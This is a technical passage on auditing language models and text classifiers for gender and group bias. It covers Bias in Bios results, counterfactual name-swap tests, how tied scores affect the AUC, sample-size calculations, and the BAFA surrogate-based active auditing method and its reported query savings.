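De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three classifiers, all far simpler than a current chat model. The first recorded which words a biography contained. The second averaged word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent word meanings. The third was a small neural network that processed the words in order.

A profession's true-positive rate gap is the share of its women whom the classifier correctly identified as members of that profession, minus the same share for its men. The gap tended to favour women in mostly female professions and men in mostly male ones. Across the 28 professions, the correlation between the gap and the proportion of women in the profession was above 0.8 for all three classifiers (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship).

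They then deleted first names and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs", and tested the classifiers again. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The gaps shrank but still correlated with the gender balance of the professions.

| Classifier | Correlation with names and pronouns | Correlation without them |
|---|---|---|
| Words present | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

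The remaining text can reveal gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained another network to predict the person's gender from the stripped biographies, and it was right 68.2% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were the most useful clues. Men and women may also describe themselves differently or specialise in different parts of a profession. So a platform that strips names and pronouns before its model reads a biography still needs an audit.

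### How a gap compounds an imbalance

Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would recognise about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men. Women would then make up 80 of the 686 surgeons it recognised, or 11.6%.

The general rule is

women found / men found = (women / men) × (true-positive rate for women / true-positive rate for men)

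For surgeons the last fraction is 0.545 / 0.71, or about 0.77, so a recruiter who relied on this classifier would see about 23% fewer women per man than there are in the profession. If a second tool with the same two rates screened the 686 surgeons, the share of women would fall to about 9.2%.

That second step assumes that the tools make different mistakes. Running the same model again on the same biographies would return the same answers and remove nobody else. But hiring can also affect the profession's later gender balance, because people who get jobs now are also future candidates. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated this for several starting imbalances, using the general relationship they had found between gender balance and gap for the neural network. The people whom the classifier recognised correctly in one round became the candidates for the next, and the imbalances grew over ten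 rounds.

### Asking a chat model for scores

The classifiers of 2019 output a score for every profession, but an auditor has to ask a chat model for these scores. In their audit of GPT-4.1-mini, Hartmann and colleagues wrote a prompt that lists the 28 professions and asks for the most likely one, along with a whole-number score from 0 to 100 for each profession. The scores must sum to 100. They used a few biographies from outside the audit pool as worked examples and set the temperature to 0. OpenAI's interface enforces a fixed answer format, so every reply contains all 28 scores.

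The auditor needs all 28 scores because a model's confidence in its own answer is a different quantity from its score for a chosen profession. If a model replies "psychologist" with a confidence of 80, the auditor can't tell whether "professor" would have received 15 or 0, so can't rank that biography among the possible professors. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) similarly requires a confidence score and the label used to grade it to refer to the same answer.

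Hartmann and colleagues measured the AUC gap between men and women for distinguishing professors from all other professions. Professor is a convenient choice because professors make up about 30% of the dataset, or roughly 15,000 people in a sample of 50,000. The same sample would contain fewer than 200 rappers. The gap for professors does not measure the gap for surgeons or nurses, but an auditor who stores the replies can calculate the AUC gaps for the other 27 professions without more queries. The auditor can also calculate true-positive rate gaps from the professions the model named.

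The direction of the published gap is unclear. Hartmann and colleagues define it as the men's AUC minus the women's, but their summary of the set-up calls the comparison "female vs. male". Their range of about 0.02 to 0.045 is therefore best read as the absolute size of the gap.

An AUC gap for one profession against the rest can also arise without any difference in how the model treats men and women, because the "rest" differs. Suppose there are only two other professions, and that for both genders the model ranks a professor above a psychologist 80% of the time and above a photographer 98% of the time. If the women who aren't professors are half psychologists and half photographers, the women's AUC is

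0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.89

If the other men are 20% psychologists and 80% photographers, the men's AUC is

0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.944

The gap of 0.054 is larger than the one in GPT-4.1-mini, and it comes entirely from the mix of professions among the other people. The auditor can remove this effect by calculating a separate AUC against each of the other professions, then averaging them with the same weights for men and women.

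The prompt also allows several biographies in one request, so the model's score for one person might depend on the other biographies in that request. Biswas and colleagues audited Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on the same dataset and avoided this problem by sending each biography separately.

### Coarse scores and ties

Chat models tend to state round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined two open models, LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each model, more than 92% of the probability on its five most likely answers fell on multiples of five. On a scale from 0 to 20 the figure was below 70%, but that scale has only 21 values, so it won't necessarily produce fewer ties. The GPT-4.1-mini set-up probably also produces many ties at zero, since a model that divides 100 points among 28 professions will usually give most of them zero.

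Tied scores can change the AUC gap if they are more common for one gender. Suppose the auditor compares 100 pairs of a professor and a non-professor for each gender. For men, the model orders 90 pairs correctly, orders 4 incorrectly, and gives tied scores to 6. For women, the counts are 84, 4, and 12.

| Treatment of the ties | Men's AUC (6 ties) | Women's AUC (12 ties) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as an error | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
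| A tie counts as half correct | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Finer scores would order three-quarters of the ties correctly | 0.945 | 0.93 | 0.015 |

The answers are the same in every row, but the gap in the first row is four times the gap in the last. Auditors should report how they counted ties and how common ties were for each gender.

If the service returns token probabilities, the auditor can get finer scores. The method in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) takes the expected value of each digit. For example, a model might write "95" after giving the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8. If the second digit is certain to be 5, the score becomes 10 × (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8) + 5 = 92. Biographies that would all have tied at 95 can then receive different scores. An auditor who sees only the text could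 instead ask the same question several times at a higher temperature and average the answers, but this takes more queries.

Scores can also differ only because of an arithmetic error. The required format guarantees 28 numbers but not that they sum to 100, and Hartmann and colleagues rescale each set so that it sums to 1. Suppose "professor" gets 95 in two biographies, but the numbers sum to 100 for one and 105 for the other. Rescaling turns these equal scores into 0.95 and about 0.905.

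Overconfidence affects an AUC less, because an AUC depends only on the order of the scores. It can still mislead a customer who applies a threshold to those scores. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

The size of a gap may also depend on how the auditor obtains the scores. In tests on eight languages, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found narrower gaps between languages when the scores came from token probabilities or repeated sampling than when the models stated them. The same may not hold for gender, but an auditor can check by scoring part of the pool in two ways.

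### Missing answers and familiar biographies

Some replies yield no usable answer, either because the model refuses or because a program can't find the number in the text. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports that, with one rewording of the prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a readable confidence in fewer than 5% of cases on three of five datasets.

Missing answers bias an audit if they are more common for one group. Suppose a model correctly identifies 70 of 100 female surgeons and 70 of 100 male ones, but 10 of its 30 failures on women are refusals and none of its failures on men are. If the auditor drops the refusals, the true-positive rate is about 78% (70 of 90) for women and 70% for men. The model appears to favour women, although a recruiter using it would find the same number of each.

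This concern is realistic because safety training can make a model react to the mention of a group. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) report in *What's in a Name?* that GPT-4 often refused to answer when a prompt stated a person's race. This is one reason they signalled race and gender through names. They obtained a number from 99.96% of 168,000 replies and replaced the missing values with the median for the same race and gender, because dropping them can cause bias.

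Biswas and colleagues avoided missing answers by restricting Llama's output to the professions on their list, so every biography received one. But a forced answer may conceal a refusal that a real user would have received. An auditor should find out whether the platform also forces answers. If it doesn't, the auditor should report the share of missing answers for each gender.

The model may also have been trained on the biographies. They come from Common Crawl, a frequent source of training text, and De-Arteaga and colleagues published their dataset in 2019. If the training data included the complete web page, the model may have memorised the sentence that the auditor removed. This is more likely for well-known people whose biographies appear on many sites. If more of them are men, memorisation will raise the model's accuracy more for men in the audit, but the model might show no such gap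 on the unknown applicants a platform handles. Replacing names with placeholders makes recall harder, and using biographies written after the model's training ended rules it out.

### Three ways to compare men and women

An auditor can compare men's and women's own biographies, change the gender cues within a single biography, or compare how often the model assigns a profession to men and women who work in the same sector.

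| Design | What differs between the two groups | What a gap shows |
|---|---|---|
| Natural biographies with true labels | The people, their texts and the gender cues | The model performs better for one gender |
| The same biography with swapped cues | Only the cues | The cues change the model's answers |
| Flag rates within one sector | The people, texts and cues, and how many really have the profession | The model assigns the profession to one gender more often |

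The GPT-4.1-mini audit uses natural biographies, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did for their main finding. This design comes closest to what a recruiter would experience, but it can't show whether a gap comes from the word "she" or from differences in the careers that women's and men's biographies describe.

#### Swapping the gender cues

De-Arteaga and colleagues also removed first names, swapped words such as "he" and "she", and counted how many predictions changed. The share was 5.5% for the simplest classifier, 12.2% for the one with averaged embeddings and 4.6% for the neural network. For some female pastors, for instance, the prediction was "teacher" with female pronouns and "pastor" with male ones. These percentages include changes in both directions, so they measure how much each classifier relies on gendered words rather than which gender it favours.

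*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal result of such a test as one where the model's probabilities for its possible answers stay roughly the same when only the demographic information in the prompt changes.

An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, ran a much larger test on four small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B. For each of the 28 professions, they drew 135 men's and 135 women's biographies with names and gendered pronouns removed. They then inserted each of 470 first names, which required more than 3.5 million prompts per model. Since every name appears in the same 270 biographies for a profession, the auditor can directly compare true-positive rates between names.

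They correlated each name's true-positive rate with the share of people with that name who are women. For Llama, the correlation was 0.68 for dietitians, 92.8% of whom are women in the dataset, and −0.55 for pastors, 24.1% of whom are women. The pattern found in 2019 therefore also appears in a far more capable model, where the name alone produces it. For one pastor's biography, Llama answered "pastor" when the name was Luis or Logan but "journalist" when it was Alejandra or Margarete.

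A correlation measures how consistently the rate rises or falls with the name's gender, not by how much. A steady difference of one percentage point could give a higher correlation than an erratic difference of ten. To judge the harm, an auditor should also report the difference in true-positive rate between women's and men's names. An and colleagues also selected the answer using the model's probabilities for the profession names, which are available from open models. An auditor who can see only the model's text would use the written answer.

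A swap test can mislead if the edit makes the biography inconsistent or changes something besides gender. In another of An and colleagues' examples, Llama correctly answered "dietitian" when the name was Bonnie but "personal trainer" when it was Hunter. The biography mentions pregnancy and becoming a new mom, so the version with a man's name contradicts itself. Changing "her husband" to "his husband" causes a similar problem, because the test then mixes gender with sexual orientation. An auditor can remove such biographies or change the related words as well.

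A first name conveys more than gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated method that swaps pronouns, first names and explicit words such as "male" in CVs. In one case it changed "Neil" to "Neila", a much rarer name. An and colleagues note that language models' outputs also depend on how common a name is and how many tokens it takes up. They used many names for each gender, which reduces the influence of any single name.

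Asking a chat model to make the edits is risky. *Matriarchy Classics* (2026), a project that reverses the genders in classic novels, found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini couldn't reliably change only the gendered words. Some models changed characters' names inconsistently. A program with a fixed word list is easier to check, though "her" needs care because it can become either "his" or "him".

Even a perfect edit shows only what the model would predict if the same text used the other gender's words, as De-Arteaga and colleagues point out. It doesn't show what the model would predict if the person had been of the other gender, since that person might have had a different career and written a different biography.

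#### Flag rates within one sector

Biswas and colleagues grouped 25 of the professions into sectors, leaving out interior designers, personal trainers and rappers. They then measured how often Llama-3.1-8B assigned a given profession to the men and women in its sector.

| Sector and profession | Men assigned it | Women assigned it | Gap, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare: nurse | 2.8% | 30.0% | −27.2 points |
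| Healthcare: physician | 57.1% | 42.3% | 14.8 points |
| Education: teacher | 3.5% | 9.8% | −6.3 points |

Comparing men and women within one sector prevents a gap from arising merely because, say, more women work in healthcare, but it doesn't account for the different jobs they hold within healthcare. Biswas and colleagues class the nurse result as "very unfair", but 90.9% of the nurses in the dataset are women, according to An and colleagues. Llama predicted "nurse" for about 1,280 of the 45,742 men and about 14,700 of the 48,985 women in the sector, so 92% of its nurse predictions were for women. If it had predicted "nurse" the same number of times, but with 90.9% of those predictions for women, the gap would have been −26.5 points.

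Nearly all of the nurse gap can therefore come from the gender makeup of the nurses, and a model that made no mistakes would also show a large gap. The gap still suits Biswas and colleagues, who needed a known one to test how auditors can pool their results. Using it to measure how well Llama recognises male nurses would be a serious error. An auditor measuring that would need to look only at actual nurses and compare true-positive rates for men and women.

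Flag rates within a sector are more useful when the auditor knows people's sectors but not their exact jobs. These rates show which people a search for physicians would return, whatever the reason.

### What the biographies leave out

The recent results for all three designs come from small models. An and colleagues say they couldn't afford to test larger ones, and their findings may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026. The dataset also limits the results in ways that a better model wouldn't fix.

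The gender label has only two values. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this erases people who don't fit either, and an auditor can't use these labels to measure how a model treats them. The dataset has no label for race. An auditor can insert names that may signal race, but can only measure how the model reacts to the names this way, not how well it serves the people who wrote the biographies.

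The biographies also cover only people with an English-language web page that introduces them by name and job title. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that these people differ from the wider workforce but think this is unlikely to undermine their findings. That is reasonable for the claim that classifiers have such gaps, but less convincing for the size of a gap, which could be quite different among job applicants who write in the first person or have no web page.

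Some labels are debatable too. A surgeon is also a physician, and many professors practise another profession on the list, but the dataset accepts only one answer. If a model calls a female surgeon a physician, the audit counts an error even though the answer is true. Such cases still matter if they happen more often to women than to men, because a recruiter searching for surgeons would miss those women.

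The task also differs from hiring. It fits the case De-Arteaga and colleagues had in mind, where a recruiter uses software to work out what people on the web do for a living. An employer choosing among ten surgeons already knows they are surgeons and wants to know which is best. Bias in Bios has no ground truth for that question. Experiments that submit the same CV under different names come closer to the employer's decision.

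## Choosing how many queries to make, and which

An auditor who sends every text in the audit pool to the model will know the pool's gap exactly. Hartmann and colleagues did this with 50,000 biographies to get a true gap for testing their method. But queries cost money, many services limit how fast a customer can send them, and an auditor who checks a model after every update must pay each time. Hartmann and colleagues add that European data protection law may require an auditor to process no more personal data than necessary. Most auditors therefore send a sample, and must decide how large it should be and how to pick it.

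### Random and stratified samples

Suppose a model wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments about group A and 8% of harmless comments about group B. The auditor doesn't know this and draws n harmless comments about each group at random. A rate p measured on n comments has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and because the two samples are independent, their variances add up:

variance of the gap = (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / n = 0.1211 / n

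A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For an interval of one percentage point either side, the auditor solves

1.96 × √(0.1211 / n) = 0.01

which gives about 4,650 non-toxic comments per group, or 9,300 queries. Toxic comments don't count towards the total. The error shrinks only with the square root of n, so an interval of half a point either side takes four times as many, about 18,600 per group.

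The calculation uses the rates that the audit is meant to measure. The auditor can take rough values from an earlier audit or a pilot of a few hundred queries. Without either, they can assume rates of 50%, where the variance is largest, and plan for about 19,200 comments per group.

A simple random sample of the whole pool uses many queries on texts the auditor doesn't need. Suppose 20% of a pool of 50,000 comments are about group B, and 80% of those are harmless. Only 16% of the pool is then harmless comments about B, so the auditor would need about 29,000 queries to collect 4,650 of them. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the pool into strata, such as "harmless comments about B", and drawing a set number at random from each.

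The auditor can sample the same number of texts from each stratum or sample in proportion to each stratum's share of the pool. Proportional sampling makes the sample resemble the pool, but it gives a small group few texts, so the estimate of that group's rate is imprecise. Equal numbers are usually better for comparing groups, and they don't distort the gap because the auditor calculates each group's rate on that group's texts alone. Hartmann and colleagues nevertheless used proportional sampling for the stratified baseline in their experiments.

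The required sample also depends on whether the auditor wants the gap in the pool or in the wider stream of comments that the pool represents. If each group has 8,000 harmless comments in the pool, estimating the pool's gap to within a point takes only about 2,940 per group, because a sample that size covers more than a third of the pool. This reduction doesn't apply to the wider stream, for which even scoring the whole pool may not be enough. CivilComments, for example, has roughly 1,970 non-toxic comments that mention transgender people. A false-positive rate of 8% measured on all of them has an interval of 1.2 points either side, and the interval for the gap between that rate and another group's would be wider.

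Each additional group needs its own queries, and making more comparisons also requires a stricter confidence level to limit chance findings. For seven groups compared with one reference group, a simple correction divides the 5% error rate by seven. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.69 and the sample in the example from 4,650 to about 8,760 comments per group.

### Testing a gap against a tolerance

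Sometimes the auditor needs only a verdict on whether the gap exceeds a tolerance. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give the total sample for such a test:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × (σ for A + σ for B) / (gap − tolerance)]²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome for a single text, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a rate p. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance that the test detects a gap of the assumed size.

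For false-positive rates of 5% and 8% and a tolerance of zero, the formula gives a total of about 2,090 harmless comments. This is less than a quarter of the 9,300 needed to measure the gap to within a point, because the auditor only has to distinguish a three-point gap from no gap. With a tolerance of two points, the auditor has to distinguish a three-point gap from a two-point gap, and the total rises to about 18,800. Audits therefore need many more comments when a regulator sets the tolerance close to the gap that models typically have.

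The formula assumes that the auditor divides the sample between groups in proportion to σ, a rule known as Neyman allocation. In the example, this means about 930 comments about A and 1,160 about B. An equal split would need only about 25 more comments in total, so running a pilot just to estimate σ is rarely worthwhile unless the two rates are very different.

Singh and colleagues give an example that compares white people with Black or African American people, using a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Detecting a gap of 9 points in the flag rate took 855 people, and detecting a gap of 11 points in the true-positive rate took 1,379. The true-positive rate needed more people despite its larger gap, mainly because only people who really earn more than $50,000 count towards it, and Singh and colleagues assume that the auditor learns who they are only after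 sampling them. With a labelled pool, the auditor can sample these people directly and avoid sampling others who don't count. Detecting a gap of 0.3 points in another metric would have taken 846,671 people.

### A worst-case sample for the AUC gap

The tutorial leaves the AUC for later work. An AUC is an average over pairs, and pairs that share a text aren't independent, so the variance formula for a simple rate doesn't apply. Hartmann and colleagues instead derive a sample size that holds for any model, using an inequality from *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, by Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues (2005).

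Suppose the auditor has n positives and n negatives from each group, which makes n² pairs per group. Replacing one text can change the order of at most n pairs, so it moves that group's AUC by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality turns such limits into a probability. It adds up the squares of the limits, here 2n × (1/n²) = 2/n, and gives

P(one group's AUC is off by t or more) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / (2/n)) = 2 exp(−nt²)

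The gap can be off by e only if at least one of the two AUCs is off by e/2. Setting t to e/2 and adding the probabilities for the two groups gives

P(the gap is off by e or more) ≤ 4 exp(−ne²/4)

To keep this below a failure probability d, the auditor needs

n ≥ (4/e²) × ln(4/d)

For an error of 0.02 and a failure probability of 0.05, n is about 43,800. This counts only the positives in one group. The auditor also needs as many negatives, and the same number of each for the other group, which makes about 175,000 texts in all. The appendix by Hartmann and colleagues has a factor of 8 instead of 4. Their derivation defines n as the number of positives in one group, so the factor should be 4. A factor of 8 would be correct if n counted all the texts in a group, positives and negatives together.

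Applying the inequality once to the gap, rather than separately to each AUC, lowers the requirement to n ≥ (2/e²) × ln(2/d), which is about 18,400, or 74,000 texts in all. This total and the earlier one both exceed the pool of 50,000, and scoring the whole pool would leave no sampling error. The inequality is a poor planning tool because it has to hold for every conceivable model, including ones far more erratic than any real classifier.

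A more realistic figure comes from the variance. Suppose the auditor matched each positive with one negative at random. They would have n independent comparisons, each correct with a probability equal to the AUC, so the share of correct ones would have a variance of AUC × (1 − AUC)/n. The usual estimate of the AUC is the average over all such matchings, and averaging can't increase the variance. For AUCs of 0.90 and 0.88, the variance of the gap is therefore at most

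(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / n = 0.1956 / n

An interval of ±0.02 then needs about 1,880 positives and 1,880 negatives per group, or about 7,500 queries in total. This estimate is still conservative. After a pilot, the auditor can get a better one by resampling the scored texts within each of the four strata, as Wang and Song did with whole templates.

### Sampling near the threshold

Some texts are more informative than others. If the model scores a comment at 0.99, it almost certainly belongs near the top of the ranking, while the comments scored around 0.5 are the ones it may put in the wrong order. Hartmann and colleagues test a rule they call power sampling, which chooses a text with score p with a probability proportional to

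(p × (1 − p))^γ

The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. With γ set to 1, a comment at 0.5 is about 25 times as likely to be sampled as one at 0.99, and a larger γ increases this ratio.

An outside auditor can't use the rule as written, because p is the audited model's own score and they would have to query the whole pool to work out which texts to query. The rule also favours hard cases, so an AUC calculated on the chosen texts describes borderline comments rather than the pool, unless the auditor weights each text to correct for its chance of selection. Hartmann and colleagues mention the risk of selection bias, but their description of the baseline includes no such weights. Selection bias probably explains why power sampling needed more queries than plain stratified sampling in both of their audits. They associate power sampling with a tutorial by Singh and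 colleagues, but the tutorial contains no such rule and uses "power" only in its statistical sense.

### Choosing queries from earlier answers

An active auditor uses the answers so far to choose the next text, which can reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose the auditor has ranked 1,000 comments by harshness and knows that the model flags everything above some cutoff. The auditor first queries the middle comment. If the model flags it, the cutoff is lower, so the auditor next queries the middle of the lower half. Otherwise, the auditor queries the middle of the upper half. Repeating this locates the cutoff within ten queries. The auditor then knows all 1,000 decisions and can calculate the flag rate gap exactly.

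Knowing what kind of model is being audited can reduce the number of queries needed. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) turned this idea into a general method for estimating the flag rate gap. The auditor knows which family the model belongs to, such as all linear classifiers, and tracks the version space, the set of models in that family that agree with every answer so far. The true gap must lie between the smallest and largest flag rate gaps in that set, so if these are no more than 2e apart, their midpoint is within e of the true gap.

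The ideal next query is the one that leaves the least work to do even if the model gives the less helpful answer. Yan and Zhang proved that no deterministic method needs fewer queries in the worst case than one that always chooses this way. They also proved that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, even approximating this choice is infeasible for large families. Their practical method uses constrained optimisation to find the models with the largest and smallest gaps among those that agree with the known answers. It then queries texts that would rule out one of the two.

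They also proved a limit on how much active auditing can help. The richer the family, the less an auditor can infer from the answer to one text about the answer to another. If the family is rich enough, there are some models and pools for which any auditor needs on the order of 1/e² queries, the same order as random sampling. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, considered families that can produce any pattern of answers on the pool. They proved that for these families, no strategy beats random sampling at guaranteeing the gap against a platform that changes its model after the audit but keeps its answers to the auditor's queries. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves a similar limit for honest platforms. The number of queries needed to learn its "bias probes", which compare groups,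 must grow with the complexity of the possible comparisons.

Large language models belong to model families that can represent a very wide range of functions. But Godinot and colleagues note that Yan and Zhang tested their method only with linear models on small datasets.

### How BAFA works

Hartmann and colleagues adapted the method to language models and to the AUC gap, and called the result BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor). The auditor can't search through all possible large language models, so BAFA searches through small surrogate models instead. These are based on BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters, and the auditor trains them on their own computer to reproduce the audited model's scores.

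The procedure has five steps.

1. The auditor draws a seed set with one text from each combination of group and label, four texts in all, and queries the audited model on them.
2. The auditor trains two surrogates. Both must match every score received so far to within a tolerance of 0.01. Subject to that, training pushes one surrogate towards the largest possible AUC gap and the other towards the smallest.
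3. The gaps of the two surrogates form an interval. Its midpoint is the current estimate, and the auditor can stop if half its width is below the target error.
4. Otherwise, both surrogates score 1,000 randomly chosen texts that the auditor hasn't yet queried. The auditor sends the audited model the 16 texts on which the two scores differ most.
5. The auditor adds the 16 answers to the others and returns to step 2.

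Step 2 can't train on an AUC directly. An AUC counts the pairs in which the positive text scores above the negative one, so it changes only when two scores swap order, and gradient-based training can't minimize or maximize such a function. BAFA replaces each count of 0 or 1 with a smooth curve that approaches 1 as the positive text's score rises above the negative's. It also enforces the tolerance with penalties that grow while a surrogate violates it.

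In step 4, selecting only by disagreement could fill the sample with one kind of text, so BAFA multiplies each disagreement by a weight that is larger for under-sampled strata. If harmless comments about Black people make up 10% of the pool but only 5% of the queries so far, their weight rises to as much as 3.

In the ten comments used earlier to explain the AUC, group A had an AUC of 5/6. Suppose the auditor has queried every comment except one toxic comment about group B, which would score 0.4. B's other toxic comment scored 0.8, and its harmless comments scored 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. Without surrogates to limit the missing score, the unqueried comment might outrank none of the harmless comments or all three. B's AUC would then lie between 3/6 and 6/6, and the AUC gap (A minus B) between −0.17 and 0.33.

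Now suppose the surrogates predict from similar comments that the missing score lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The comment then outranks one or two of the harmless ones, so B's AUC is 4/6 or 5/6 and the gap is between 0 and 0.17. This narrows the interval by two-thirds without another query. But if the audited model is unlike the surrogates and would give this comment 0.05, the true gap is 0.33, outside the interval.

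The disagreement rule only approximately identifies which text matters. If one surrogate gives a toxic comment 0.75 and the other gives it 1.0, while every harmless comment about the group scores below 0.7, the model's answer won't change any ranking. The rule still selects this comment over one with scores of 0.45 and 0.55, even though the second comment might change places with several others.

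A second version, BAFA-BO, adds Bayesian optimisation. It uses a separate statistical model to learn from earlier rounds which kinds of text narrowed the interval, and it avoids selecting near-duplicates. The simpler disagreement rule reached the stricter target sooner in both audits, although Hartmann and colleagues had expected BAFA-BO to do better.

BAFA keeps the two extreme models and the midpoint from Yan and Zhang, but not their way of choosing queries, which relies on a surrogate that imitates the audited model well. Hartmann and colleagues found that a BERT surrogate needed roughly 500 to 750 answers before its AUC gap matched that of the audited model. BAFA's surrogates don't have to imitate the audited model as closely, because BAFA uses them to rank the candidates and takes its constraints only from real answers.

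### The published savings

The team ran each method 20 times on each of two audits, with different random seeds. The toxicity audit compared comments about white people with comments about Black people, using a HateBERT classifier that the team had biased through its training labels, giving it an AUC gap of about 0.14. The biography audit tested GPT-4.1-mini, with professor as the target profession. "Queries to 0.02" is the number of queries at which the absolute error, averaged over the 20 runs, first fell below 0.02.

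| Method | CivilComments: queries to 0.02 | CivilComments: error at 250 queries | Bias in Bios: queries to 0.02 | Bias in Bios: error at 250 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power sampling | 8,436 | 0.108 | 5,396 | 0.065 |
| Stratified sampling | 5,956 | 0.064 | 1,748 | 0.043 |
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 1,204 | 0.096 | 772 | 0.023 |
| Surrogate interval with stratified sampling | 457 | 0.030 | 512 | 0.024 |
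| BAFA-BO | 256 | 0.021 | 356 | 0.022 |
| BAFA with disagreement | 144 | 0.020 | 340 | 0.022 |

BAFA needed 41 times fewer queries than stratified sampling on CivilComments and 5 times fewer on Bias in Bios. The fourth row shows how much each part of the method contributes, because it estimates the gap with surrogates but draws the texts by stratified sampling. On CivilComments, the surrogate estimator alone cut the queries from 5,956 to 457, a factor of 13, and active selection cut them to 144, a further factor of about 3. On Bias in Bios, the factors were 3.4 and 1.5. Most of the saving therefore comes from using surrogates to estimate the scores of unqueried texts. An auditor who finds active selection too complicated could use surrogates with a stratified sample and keep most of the saving.

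The factor of 41 is uncertain. The 95% interval for stratified sampling runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries, and the interval for BAFA runs from 98 to 190. The published errors also suggest that stratified sampling needs fewer queries than the factor of 41 implies. Its mean error was 0.064 at 250 queries and 0.039 at 1,000. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, as expected, it reaches 0.02 between 2,600 and 3,800 queries. BAFA would then be about 18 to 26 times more efficient, which is still a large improvement.

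The baseline could also have been stronger. By the variance argument above, a sample with n positives and n negatives from each group has a gap variance of at most 0.5/n, whatever the model. With 1,250 texts of each kind, 5,000 in total, the standard deviation is at most 0.02, and the mean error can't exceed it. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 3,200 queries are enough to keep the mean error within 0.02. So a balanced sample would have needed fewer queries than the published 5,956, without any surrogate, provided the pool has enough toxic comments about each group.

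A mean error of 0.02 is also a weaker result than an interval of ±0.02. If errors follow a bell curve with a mean size of 0.02, one audit in twenty is off by more than about 0.05. Errors of that size matter little when the true gap is 0.14, because an auditor who ran BAFA once on the biased classifier would still almost certainly learn that it ranks comments about Black people less well.

### Small gaps

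The biographies are a harder test because the true gap was only 0.02 to 0.045. An audit that is typically off by 0.02 may report a gap of nearly zero, or one in the wrong direction. If the true gap is 0.03 and the errors follow a bell curve, about one in nine audits with a mean error of 0.02 would get the direction wrong.

An auditor who made no queries and answered "zero" would have an error of 0.02 to 0.045 here, which already meets the looser target of 0.05 for which Hartmann and colleagues also report results. This is why the 95% interval for stratified sampling in those results starts at only four queries. With one professor and one non-professor of each gender, the estimated gap is exactly zero whenever the model orders both pairs correctly, and zero is close enough to count as success. The number of queries needed to reach 0.05 on this dataset is therefore a poor measure of a method's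 quality.

Nor was BAFA the most accurate method throughout the biography audit.

| Method | Error at 100 queries | Error at 250 queries | Error at 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAFA with disagreement | 0.098 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| BAFA-BO | 0.107 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Stratified sampling | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.025 |

With 100 queries, BAFA was less accurate than stratified sampling. With 1,000, Bayesian optimisation alone had an error of 0.012 against BAFA's 0.018, although their 95% intervals overlap slightly. This simpler method chooses texts using a statistical model of their content and calculates the gap directly from the audited model's answers, without using surrogates to bound it. BAFA's error hardly changed between 250 and 1,000 queries, probably because the surrogates differ consistently from GPT-4.1-mini and more answers reduce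 the resulting error only slowly. On CivilComments, where the surrogates and the audited classifier were both versions of BERT, BAFA's error at 1,000 queries was 0.010.

To determine the direction of a small gap, the auditor needs a sample designed for that purpose. If the AUCs are near 0.9 and the gap is 0.03, a balanced random sample of about 6,300 biographies would have 80% power to detect the gap. That number is based on the cautious variance above, so a pilot might show that fewer biographies are enough.

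### How far to trust the interval

An auditor could accept an imprecise estimate if the interval around it were reliable. Hartmann and colleagues checked more than 1,200 rounds for each combination of method and dataset to see how often BAFA's interval contained the true gap.

| | CivilComments | Bias in Bios |
|---|---|---|
| BAFA with disagreement | 95.4% | 33.3% |
| BAFA-BO | 99.9% | 37.0% |

On the biographies, the interval missed the true gap in about two rounds out of three. The average miss, counting the other rounds as zero, was just under 0.01. Hartmann and colleagues still consider the width useful as a rough guide because the average miss is below their target of 0.02, but 0.01 is between a fifth and a half of the gap. The width was also a weak guide to the size of the error on this dataset, with a correlation of about 0.4, compared with 0.74 to 0.85 on CivilComments. They advise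 treating the interval as a proxy rather than a guarantee when the surrogate and the audited model have different architectures, as is normal in an audit of a commercial service.

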